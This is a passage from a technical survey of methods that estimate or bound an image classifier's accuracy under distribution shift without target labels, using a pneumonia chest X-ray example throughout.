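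Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be assumed by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photographs of the same categories. As they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, calibration error rose on both datasets, and it was higher on CINIC-10. The bound is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when a user most needs it. But error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between them levelled off, so disagreement tracked error more closely than the theory can explain.

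### Agreement on the line

Miller and colleagues observed that when many models' target accuracy is plotted against their source accuracy, the points often fall close to a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) later reported in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that plotting the target agreement rates of pairs of networks against their source agreement rates often gives nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user can fit the line to agreement rates and then use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy.

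The lines are straight only after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. With agr for the share of inputs on which networks f and f′ give the same prediction, the two relations are

Φ⁻¹(acc_T(f)) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_S(f)) + b

Φ⁻¹(agr_T(f, f′)) = a · Φ⁻¹(agr_S(f, f′)) + b,

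with the same slope a and intercept b in both.

Suppose one pair of pneumonia classifiers agrees on 92% of source films and 79.5% of target films, and another pair agrees on 84% and 69%. On probit axes, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. A classifier with a source accuracy of 90% has an estimated target accuracy of Φ(0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3), or 77%. With more classifiers, least squares fits the line to all the pairs. Baek and colleagues call this method ALine-S.

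Their second version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreement rates on the target. Subtracting one relation from the other removes b and gives an equation for every pair, where "mean" is the average over the two networks:

mean Φ⁻¹(acc_T) = Φ⁻¹(agr_T) + a · [ mean Φ⁻¹(acc_S) − Φ⁻¹(agr_S) ].

The only unknowns are the target accuracies, and three networks give enough equations to solve for them. Suppose two networks each have a source accuracy of 90% and agree on 92% of source films but only 77% of target films. With the same line, ALine-S still estimates a target accuracy of 77% for each, while this equation gives an average of about 74%.

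Baek and colleagues tested both versions on collections of at least 150 networks for most datasets and 50 for ImageNetV2, a newly collected ImageNet test set. The table gives the R² of the agreement line, followed by mean absolute errors in points:

| Target data | R² | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 0.997 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
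| CIFAR-10.2, newly collected photographs | 0.996 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tumour tissue | 0.226 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.424 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

When the line fits well, both versions of ALine are much more accurate than plain disagreement and about as accurate as ATC. ATC did worse on networks with low target accuracy, while ALine-D did about equally well regardless of target accuracy.

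The method fails on the tumour and wildlife datasets. Neither agreement nor accuracy follows a line there, so networks with the same source accuracy can have very different target accuracy. Users can detect this without any labels, because the linear fit to agreement has a low R². This check is an advantage over ATC and average confidence, which have no equivalent.

But a high R² shows only that agreement follows a line, and the accuracy line could still be different. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement had an R² of 0.996, but its slope was 0.84 and the accuracy slope was 0.77, a statistically significant difference. Agreement often follows a line for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other models that aren't neural networks too, but that line differs from the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues offer no theory of why the lines match for neural networks.

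A hospital can use copies of a single network saved during training instead of training 150 networks. Pairs of these copies give accuracy estimates with errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2. The method estimates each network's accuracy, so it can also rank the networks, but when target accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy, source accuracy already gives the same ranking.

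### Fine-tuned foundation models

Many current classifiers start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and receive only light further training. Classifiers that start from the same foundation model may share most of their mistakes. If they do, their agreement stays high on the target data while their accuracy falls, so the line relating source agreement to target agreement no longer matches the corresponding line for accuracy.

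*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies differ: new random weights in the last layer, a different order of training examples, or a different random 10% of the training data. Only random last layers reliably produced matching lines. The table gives ALine-D's mean absolute percentage error, which is relative to the true score, so an estimate of 55% for a true 50% is an error of 10%:

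| What differs between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's starting weights | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Choice of data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

The image classifiers used CLIP, which matches images to text, with only the last layer trained. Source and target agreement were strongly linearly correlated with all three methods. With reordered or resampled data, though, the line lay close to the diagonal, where target agreement equals source agreement. A user would see a high R² and conclude that the shift reduced accuracy only slightly. The R² check, which works for ordinary networks, can therefore pass here even when the accuracy estimate is far too high.

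The collection can also consist of networks built on different foundation models. Classifiers fine-tuned from GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and several other language models all fell on one accuracy line, and their agreement rates followed the same line. On questions about Amazon reviews, ALine-D had a percentage error of 3.6, compared with 24.4 for ATC. The researchers had to adapt ATC for this task because an answer consists of a start and an end position in a text. On ImageNetV2, ATC had the lower error, at 3.0 compared with 8.4 for ALine-D.

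These comparisons leave out shifts where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less, including the tumour and wildlife datasets, so they show how the method performs only when its own check passes. The method also fails for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

### Regression on simulated shifts

A hospital with only one network can't compute agreement rates, but it can see how accuracy changes when it alters its own labelled films. Deng and Zheng turn this idea into a regression:

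1. They take a labelled "seed" set from the source that the classifier hasn't seen in training.
2. They make a new dataset by replacing the background of every image with patches of an unrelated photograph, then applying three of six changes, such as rotation, brightness and colour. The labels carry over, so they can measure the classifier's accuracy on the altered set.
3. They repeat this for 3,000 sets of handwritten digits, or 1,000 sets of photographs.
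4. They summarise each set by statistics of the classifier's features and fit a model that predicts accuracy from the summary.
5. They compute the same statistics for the unlabelled target and read off the predicted accuracy.

The simplest summary is the Fréchet distance between the source and the altered set. With μ for the mean of the features and Σ for their covariance matrix, it is

‖μ_S − μ‖² + Tr( Σ_S + Σ − 2(Σ_S Σ)^½ ).

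For a single feature, this distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean moves from 2 to 5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10. Distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91 among the simulated sets, so Deng and Zheng first fitted a straight line from distance to accuracy. They then trained a small neural network that uses the distance, the mean and a compressed version of the covariance.

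The table gives the results on real datasets, in per cent. The digit classifier learned from MNIST and the photograph classifier from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

| Target data | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS digits | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal photographs | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech photographs | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
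| ImageNet photographs | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

Among the photographs, the straight line does worst on Caltech, whose images show prominent objects on plain backgrounds. These images are easy to classify but look very different from COCO's cluttered scenes, so the distance is large and the line predicts a low accuracy. The neural network also receives the mean, which depends on which direction the features moved, and its error on Caltech was 4 points, compared with 14 for the line.

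Either model is fitted only to the relation between statistics and accuracy in the simulated sets. A real shift can produce the same statistics as a simulated one but a different accuracy, in which case the regression returns the simulated shift's accuracy. Every altered set also keeps the seed set's labels, so the share of each category never changes. If a regression for the pneumonia classifier were built this way, its training sets would all have the same prevalence, although a change in prevalence alone more than doubled the error rate in the earlier label-shift example.

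Deng and Zheng acknowledge that their transformations must approximate the variation in real data, and that a target set with entirely different categories would still receive an accuracy estimate, but a wrong one. When they edited the real photographs with changes absent from the simulation, such as shearing and cut-out patches, the neural network's accuracy estimates were off by 0.5 to 5.8 points across six edited sets. This is reassuring for mildly unfamiliar changes, but a new scanner or patient population would differ from the simulated changes much more than shearing does.

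### Confidence and the spread of predictions

Confidence can stay high when a shift makes a classifier put nearly everything in a few categories. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend scores that combine confidence with dispersity, the evenness of the predictions over the categories. Their best one starts from a matrix P with a row of softmax values for each of n inputs and a column for each of k categories. The score is

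(sum of the singular values of P) / √( min(n, k) · n ).

The numerator, called the nuclear norm, is large when the rows are confident and point to many different categories. Working the formula out for two categories shows how it responds:

| Predictions on a large batch | Score |
|---|---|
| Half pneumonia, half healthy, all with confidence 1 | 1.00 |
| Half pneumonia, half healthy, all with confidence 0.9 | 0.90 |
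| All healthy with confidence 1 | 0.71 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.50 |

Average confidence can't distinguish the first row from the third. Across tests on four collections of shifted images, the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.984 with accuracy, compared with 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for average confidence. The gap was larger for some networks, such as a ConvNeXt tested on corrupted ImageNet images, where average confidence had an R² of 0.543 and the nuclear norm 0.967.

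Like entropy, though, the score can be converted to an accuracy estimate only with a line fitted on labelled datasets. Here the shifts in those datasets are simulated, so the method relies on the same assumption as Deng and Zheng's regression. In the paper's plots, natural variants of ImageNet lay close to a line fitted on artificial corruptions.

Without that line, the score can still rank several classifiers on one unlabelled dataset. Deng and colleagues tested this with large collections of models, including 180 ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the rank correlation between score and true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

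| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Tumour tissue | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Average over 13 datasets | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

ATC ranks models almost perfectly when the target closely resembles the source, but nearly at random on the noisy images and tumour tissue. The nuclear norm is rarely the best score on a dataset but never fails badly.

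The nuclear norm works poorly when some categories are much rarer than others. If 1.2% of patients have pneumonia, as in the NIH films, a classifier that is right and fully confident about every film scores only 0.78, less than the second row of the two-category table. Deng and colleagues tested the nuclear norm on versions of corrupted ImageNet with uneven categories. It was reliable only when the rarest category had at least 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence was reliable at every level of imbalance they tested, so a hospital would have little reason to prefer the nuclear norm for a disease that affects one patient in eighty.

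### A foundation model as outside evidence

Every score computed from the classifier's own output inherits its biases. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, bring in a second opinion from CLIP or a similar model, SigLIP. Both can classify images they weren't trained to classify, by matching each image to the categories' names. The method, FRAP, has four steps:

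1. It chooses a temperature for the foundation model that brings its probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's on the unlabelled target images. Without this step, CLIP's probabilities are nearly equal for all categories.
2. For each image, it averages the two models' probabilities, weighting each model by its confidence.
3. It multiplies the classifier's probability for each category by the averaged one and adds up the products. The sum is the image's score.
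4. It sets a threshold on labelled source data, as ATC does, and estimates the error as the share of target images below it.

Suppose the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 and the foundation model gives it 0.7. The weights are 0.56 and 0.44, the averaged probability is 0.81, and the score is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.75. If the foundation model gives pneumonia only 0.3, the score drops to 0.61.

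FRAP thus returns an accuracy estimate, with no line to fit. It also passes or fails each image, like a check model, but Li and colleagues compare only the total with the labels. Their tests cover 18 groups of target datasets, with classifiers saved at different stages of training. The table gives mean absolute errors in points for some of the groups, next to ATC and COTT:

| Target data | ATC | COTT | FRAP with CLIP | FRAP with SigLIP |
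|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural variants | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 14.1 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Satellite images | 2.6 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 10.3 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Average over all 18 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

The advantage over COTT averages only 0.2 points, but individual results include large gains and losses. On handwritten digits, plain average confidence had an error of 2.0 points, a sixth of the error of FRAP with CLIP. The baselines' errors also depend on the classifiers tested. Lu and colleagues measured an error of 1.7 points for COTT on corrupted CIFAR-10, while Li and colleagues measured 9.6.

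Li and colleagues also varied the second opinion to find out how much it contributes. The table gives the average error in points:

| Version | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the foundation model's predictions as the true labels | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| FRAP with a fixed temperature | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| FRAP with the temperature chosen on the target | 6.5 | 7.3 |

Combining the models clearly beats relying on the foundation model alone. The best result in the table comes from SigLIP with a fixed temperature, so choosing the temperature on the target data doesn't always help. When random probabilities replaced the foundation model's, the average error was 8.1 points, slightly lower than ATC's. The foundation model's knowledge therefore reduces the error by about 1.6 points with CLIP and 0.8 with SigLIP.

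Li and colleagues acknowledge that FRAP's accuracy depends on how well the foundation model generalises, and they leave open how to choose one for a new task. How much FRAP would add for chest X-rays therefore depends on how well the foundation model performs on them.

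## Guarantees: upper bounds on error and the option to abstain

A hospital faces one particular shift, so it can't judge its risk well from a method's average error over many benchmark shifts. In tests by Rosenfeld and Garg, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 6.7 points on average. They were too high in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points, while underestimates averaged only about 2.7 points. Suppose the hospital requires an accuracy of at least 80%, and ATC estimates 85%. If that estimate is 8 points too high, the hospital will deploy a classifier that is 77% accurate. Collecting more unlabelled films wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it comes from the shift and not from sampling noise.

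No method can guarantee anything for every shift, so a guarantee for a particular shift needs an assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg state their assumption explicitly and derive an upper bound on the error from it. Researchers in learning theory have instead let the algorithm abstain.

### From an exact identity to a bound

Let y* be the rule that gives each input its true label, and suppose it is the same at both hospitals. For two classifiers f and h, let dis_S(f, h) and dis_T(f, h) be the shares of source and target inputs on which their predictions differ. The disagreement discrepancy is

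Δ(f, h) = dis_T(f, h) − dis_S(f, h).

A classifier's error rate is its disagreement with y*, so

err_T(f) = err_S(f) + Δ(f, y*).

This equation is exact but doesn't help by itself, because Δ(f, y*) is the unknown rise in error. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic h, trained to agree with f on source data and disagree with it on target data. If the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's, meaning Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, h), then

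err_T(f) ≤ err_S(f) + Δ(f, h).

Suppose a pneumonia classifier has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source films and 28% of target films. The discrepancy is 25 points, so the target error is at most 35%.

The critic must be a fairly simple function. Otherwise it could copy the classifier on every source film and contradict it on every target film, and the bound would be close to 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear functions of the classifier's features or logits. If y* is one of these functions, the best critic satisfies the assumption automatically. If it isn't, the argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to make the classifier look wrong on target films, while nobody chose the true labels for that purpose.

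Older bounds from domain adaptation depend on how well a class of functions can tell source inputs from target inputs. Zech and colleagues' network identified a film's hospital almost perfectly, so a bound based on such networks would allow almost any error rate. Finding a critic is harder than telling the hospitals apart, because the critic must contradict the classifier on target films while reproducing its predictions on source films.

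### The cost of a finite sample

The hospital has to measure these quantities on held-out samples of n_S source inputs and n_T target inputs. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ if we add

√( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) ).

This term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Each target input adds 1/n_T to the measured bound if the critic disagrees with the classifier, and nothing otherwise. Each source input adds 1/n_S if the two make the same mistake, subtracts 1/n_S if only the critic is wrong, and otherwise adds nothing. A source input's contribution therefore has a range of 2/n_S, and the factor of 4 appears because the inequality uses the square of that range.

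With 10,000 source films and a failure rate δ of 1%, the term is about 19 points for 68 target films, 7 for 500 and 4 for 5,000. It never drops below 3 points, however many target films the hospital collects. In the example with 5,000 target films, the term raises the bound from 35% to 39%, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 61%. The 1% failure rate covers unlucky samples but not the chance that the assumption is false.

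### How often the bound holds

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on shifts from 11 collections of images. They report coverage, the share of cases in which the true error is no higher than the predicted one. An estimator that is equally likely to be too high or too low has a coverage of about 50%. The table covers classifiers trained without domain-adversarial methods:

| Method | MAE (points) | Coverage | Average overestimate of accuracy, when too high |
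|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Bound, critic on logits | 15.0 | 99% | 0.1 |
| Bound on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

When the critic used the logits, the bound failed in about one case in 90. The guaranteed accuracy was on average 15 points below the true accuracy, so a classifier with an accuracy of 80% might get a guarantee of only 65%. A critic with access to all the features can disagree with the classifier in more ways, so its bound fails less often but is almost twice as loose. Some target datasets had as few as 68 images, and for those the sampling term alone accounts for much of the gap.

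A hospital could also subtract a safety margin from ATC's estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg chose a margin that gave 95% coverage on all but one dataset, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. The margin raised ATC's coverage to 94% and its MAE to 15.0 points, the same MAE as the bound's. The bound's advantage over a simple margin is mainly in the rare cases where the estimate is still too high. When the adjusted ATC estimate was too high, it was off by 8.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the bound.

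Target labels that arrive later can confirm the assumption if the measured target error is far enough below the measured bound. A gap that large means that either the assumption holds or the samples were extremely unrepresentative. With 10,000 source films, 5,000 target films and a one-in-a-million risk of wrongly confirming the assumption, the gap must be about 9 points. Among shifts with at least 500 target images, this test confirmed the assumption for 56% when the critic used features and 26% when it used logits. The other cases remain undecided, since an error close to the bound doesn't refute the assumption.

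The critic's training gives a rough warning, without target labels, when the bound leaves little margin above the true error. When Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the critic to too few features, it took longer to match the classifier on source data, and its agreement with the classifier rose less steadily. They turned this pattern into a score that correlates roughly with the margin.

### Features that hide the shift

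The coverage of the logit-based bound dropped to 75% for classifiers trained with domain-adversarial methods, which make source and target features hard to tell apart. Any critic provides a simple rule for guessing where a film came from: guess "target" if the critic and classifier disagree, and "source" if they agree. With equal numbers of source and target films, this rule is right with probability

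½ · (1 − dis_S(f, h)) + ½ · dis_T(f, h) = (1 + Δ(f, h)) / 2.

A critic with a discrepancy of 25 points would therefore identify the origin of 62.5% of films. If training has made the features so similar that no such rule can identify more than 55%, then no critic can have a discrepancy above 10 points. The classifier's true error may still have risen by 30 points, because matching the features can put pneumonia films where healthy ones used to be. Domain-adversarial training thus reduces the discrepancy that the bound depends on, but not necessarily the error.

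The bound from a critic using the full features still held in every case, with an MAE of 19.2 points. ATC's coverage for these classifiers was only 18%, so the logit-based bound was still safer, but a hospital could no longer treat it as a guarantee. A buyer would need to know how the developers trained the classifier.

### Finding a critic that is pessimistic enough

The bound also depends on finding a critic with a large discrepancy. The number of disagreements doesn't change smoothly with the critic's parameters, so training uses a smooth substitute. For disagreement, Rosenfeld and Garg penalise the critic when its logit for the classifier's category exceeds the average of its other logits.

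*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proves that this substitute can fail with more than two categories, even with unlimited data. To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should contradict the classifier on every input that is more common in the target than in the source. With ten categories, the substitute instead makes the critic agree with the classifier on inputs that are 56% to 100% as common in the source as in the target. The measured discrepancy is then too small, so the bound looks tighter than it should.

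The paper's replacement penalises only the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's category, so the critic can divide the rest freely among the other categories. It produced the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For small values of δ, however, bounds based on either substitute failed more often than δ allows.

Mishra and Liu change the critic in the opposite direction, to make the bound tighter. Where source and target overlap, the ordinary objective trains the critic both to agree and to disagree with the classifier on similar inputs, which made the critic needlessly pessimistic in their simulations. Their overlap-aware version, ODD, trains another model to tell target inputs from source inputs and weights each target disagreement by the probability that the input comes from the target. A disagreement on a film with a probability of 0.2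 gets a weight of 0.2. The bound then requires the further assumption that the classifier's errors in the overlap contribute no more to its target error than to its source error.

| Critic and classifier | MAE, original bound | MAE, ODD | Coverage, original bound | Coverage, ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.9 | 99% | 93% |
| Features, ordinary training | 28.4 | 25.4 | 100% | 99% |
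| Logits, domain-adversarial training | 8.8 | 7.4 | 75% | 73% |

ODD brings the logit-based bound more than 3 points closer to the true accuracy, but the resulting bound failed in almost 7% of cases. With δ set at 1%, it should fail in at most about 1% if its assumptions always held. The failures were usually small, overestimating accuracy by 2.9 points on average. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain model sometimes overestimates the overlap, which makes the critic agree too often.

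Both versions assume that both hospitals use the same labelling rule. Mishra and Liu also give a general form that adds a term λ, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single allowed function can achieve. If the hospitals label identical films differently, λ is positive, and measuring it requires target labels.

### A worst case, not a list of errors

The bound uses only the number of disagreements, so it can hold even when none of them falls on an error. Suppose the classifier misreads 100 of 1,000 target films and the critic contradicts it on 280 others, all of which the classifier read correctly. The bound holds, because the 28% disagreement rate exceeds the 10% error rate, but a radiologist given only the films in disagreement would see none of the 100 errors.

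Two equally good critics can also flag entirely different films. Suppose the earlier hospital has two new scanners that produce equally many films, and a linear critic can reverse the classifier's predictions for either scanner but not for both. The two possible critics have the same discrepancy, and training may find either one, depending on the random starting weights. Whichever critic it finds shows that errors on that scanner's films would be consistent with the source labels, but not that they occur.

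### Abstaining on single inputs

The critic can still support a guarantee for single inputs if the classifier abstains whenever the two disagree. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach as PQ learning, named for the source distribution P and target distribution Q. The true labelling rule y* must belong to a known class C, such as the linear rules, and must be the same in both distributions, but the target distribution can otherwise be anything.

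Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier f in C with as few mistakes as possible on the labelled source data.
2. Search C for the critic that agrees with f on the source inputs and disagrees with it on as many accepted target inputs as possible. At the start, all inputs are accepted.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the target inputs, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

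Each round removes more than ε of the target inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, f's errors on accepted inputs make up at most ε of the target sample. This is because f and y* both fit the source labels perfectly, so y* is a permitted critic. If these errors made up more than ε of the sample, y* would disagree with f on all of them, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never abstains on a source training input, because a single disagreement there lowers a critic's score by more than disagreements on the whole target sample could raise it.

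The guarantee limits both the share of target inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong and the share of new source inputs on which it abstains. The classifier may abstain on any number of target inputs, including ones it would have labeled correctly, so the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms on the target.

Any limit on target abstentions has to depend on how much the two distributions differ. In the earlier example, film A makes up 50% of source films and 70% of target films, and film B makes up the rest. The total variation distance, the share of films we would have to swap to turn one mix into the other, is 20%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the abstention rate can rise by at most this distance, so an algorithm that abstains on 1% of source films abstains on at most 21% of target films. A second result lowers this limit to 1.4%, because no film is more than 1.4 times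 as common in the target as in the source. If a new scanner makes every film unlike the source films, neither result rules out abstaining on all of them.

A one-dimensional example shows what the unlabelled target inputs contribute. Suppose a patient has pneumonia exactly when some measurement from their film lies in an unknown interval. In the source data, patients with pneumonia have values between 3 and 5, and healthy patients have values below 2 or above 7. The interval must start between 2 and 3 and end between 5 and 7, so the algorithm can abstain in those two ranges and be certain everywhere else. If the source contains no pneumonia, the interval could be in any gap between source values. The algorithm can abstain on every gap that contains more than k target films and predict "healthy" elsewhere. It makes at most k errors because the true interval fits inside one gap. A method that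 ignores the target inputs can't detect which gaps have filled up, as one might when a new disease appears.

These worst-case guarantees need a lot of data. If d is the VC dimension of C, the largest number of inputs that rules in C can label in every possible way, and there are n source and n target inputs, let

ε* = √( 8d · ln(2n) / n ) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, accepted errors make up at most 2ε* of target inputs, and the algorithm abstains on at most ε* of source inputs. For d = 10 and δ = 1%, these limits are 6.8% and 3.4% with a million source inputs and a million target inputs, and 20% and 10% with 100,000 of each. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the rate √(d/n) except by constant and logarithmic factors. Without a shift, the error falls in proportion to d/n.

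The guarantee weakens when no rule in C is perfect. If the best rule has an error of η on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee errors and abstentions below a level proportional to √η, and √η is 10% when η is 1%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a more detailed limit for certain classes. For a comparison rule with source error λ_S and target error λ_T, accepted errors are at most

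λ_T + R · (λ_S + err_S(f)) + ε,

where R is a chosen number above 1. If all three error rates are 1% and R is 5, this comes to 11% plus ε.

Rejectron trains its own classifier, so it doesn't suit the second hospital, which has bought one. A variant called URejectron can be used with a separately trained classifier. It chooses where to abstain without using any labels, by searching for pairs of rules that agree on source inputs and disagree on target inputs. This search is harder than Rejectron's, and URejectron may abstain more often than necessary.

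Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstentions can be unfair. Commercial systems that classified gender from photographs were much less accurate for people with darker skin, and abstaining mostly on their photographs could also harm them. At the hospital, an algorithm could meet its guarantee while sending nearly every film from one group of patients back to the queue.

### Accepting or refusing a whole dataset

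The aggregate counterpart, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), makes one decision for the entire batch. The algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either rejects the target dataset or accepts it and returns a classifier. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) requires that, with high probability, any classifier the algorithm returns has target error at most ε. The algorithm must also accept, with high probability, when the source and target inputs have the same distribution.

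| | PQ learning | TDS learning |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | predict or abstain on each input | accept or refuse the whole dataset |
| Limit on errors | accepted errors are at most ε of target inputs | after acceptance, target error is at most ε |
| Limit on caution | abstains on at most ε of source inputs | accepts if the input distributions are equal |
| No promise about | how often it abstains on the target | accepting a harmless shift |

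TDS algorithms check only the differences between the two input distributions that matter for the class of rules, because testing whether the distributions are equal would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. For a linear rule whose boundary passes through the origin, the algorithm can use source labels to determine the boundary's direction within a small angle. The boundaries that are still possible disagree only on inputs in a thin wedge. All the mistakes must be in this wedge, so if 1% of target films fall there, the error is at most 1%. The algorithm therefore decides about the whole dataset by counting the inputs on which a pointwise method would have to abstain.

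That method fails for linear boundaries in general, so the paper also uses moment matching. The algorithm compares the averages of features, and of products of up to k features, between source and target, and rejects the dataset if any differ too much. This works for classes whose rules lie between two polynomials that are close together on average. The feature and product averages determine how far apart the polynomials are on the target, and so how much the error can grow.

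Certifying a classifier can be much harder than training one. For the class of convex regions, with normally distributed source inputs, ordinary learning algorithms run in time that grows roughly as 2^√d, where d is now the number of features, but every TDS algorithm needs time exponential in d.

### How the two guarantees are related

We can turn a PQ algorithm into a TDS algorithm by counting the target inputs on which it abstains and accepting the dataset if there are few. Suppose errors on the films it does classify amount to at most 1% of all target films. If it abstains on 2%, the classifier's error over the whole dataset is at most 3%. If it abstains on 40%, the TDS algorithm rejects the dataset, although the hospital could have used the predictions on the other 60%.

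The 2026 result of Klivans and colleagues mentioned earlier does the reverse conversion, turning refusals of whole datasets into abstentions on single inputs. It starts from an algorithm that tends to accept a set of m source inputs and refuse a set of m target inputs. If we replace the source inputs with target inputs one at a time, at least one replacement must account for 1/m or more of the total fall in the chance of acceptance. With the other inputs held fixed, whether the algorithm accepts the set is weak evidence of whether the input in that position came from the source or the target.

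Because of the equivalence, a known difficulty in PQ learning also applies to TDS learning. An efficient algorithm of either kind that learned linear rules for every source distribution would also learn DNF formulas (conditions of the form "A and B, or C and D") efficiently, which is a long-standing open problem. Existing efficient algorithms avoid this difficulty by making assumptions about the source, for instance that its inputs follow a normal distribution. Klivans and colleagues showed that PQ learning of linear rules is efficient for any source distribution if the algorithm can request labels for source inputs of its choice before it sees the target.

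### A sharper benchmark

When no rule is perfect, the standard guarantee for TDS learning allows a target error of opt + λ + ε. Here opt is the lowest source error of any rule in the class, and λ, as in Mishra and Liu's general bound, is the lowest sum of source and target error for a single rule. If there is no shift and the best rule has an error of 5%, then λ is 10% and the guarantee allows an error of 15% plus ε, at least three times that of the best rule.

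Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removed the first term. The paper defines the shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier f as

M(f) = max over h in C of [ dis_T(f, h) − err_S(h) ].

The disagreement discrepancy subtracts the critic's disagreement with the classifier on source data, whereas M(f) subtracts the critic's source error, so a critic that mislabels many source examples contributes less. If the critic from the first example misclassifies 12% of source films, it contributes 28 − 12 = 16 points, although another critic may contribute more. M(f) cannot exceed the classifier's source error plus the largest disagreement discrepancy in C, because two classifiers can only disagree on an example if at least one of them is wrong.

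The bound takes two steps. Let h* be the rule with the lowest total error, λ. Wherever f is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or f disagrees with h*, so

err_T(f) ≤ err_T(h*) + dis_T(f, h*) ≤ err_T(h*) + err_S(h*) + M(f) = λ + M(f).

A TDS algorithm that accepts only when M(f) is at most ε therefore guarantees an error of at most λ + ε. In the example, this is 10% plus ε instead of 15%. Stavropoulos shows that the known efficient methods can meet this stricter standard if they train the classifier differently, though the classifier may then have to make some predictions at random.

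M(f) depends only on source labels and target inputs, but λ depends on the missing target labels. A looser labelling standard at the second hospital, like the one at Mount Sinai, would raise λ even if the films stayed the same.

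## Combining the two families, and choosing between them

A hospital can score every film with a pointwise method and then use the average score to judge the classifier on the whole dataset. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test of whether a classifier has lost too much accuracy on a user's data.

### The suitability filter

The developer of the classifier needs two labelled source datasets that played no part in training it, and the hospital supplies unlabelled films. The filter then works in four steps:

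1. On one labelled dataset, compute twelve signals for each input from the classifier's output, such as confidence, entropy, energy and the gap between the top two logits.
2. Fit a logistic regression that turns these signals into a probability s(x) that the classifier is right.
3. Average s(x) over the other labelled dataset and over the hospital's films.
4. Test whether the hospital's average is at most m below the source average, where m is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy.

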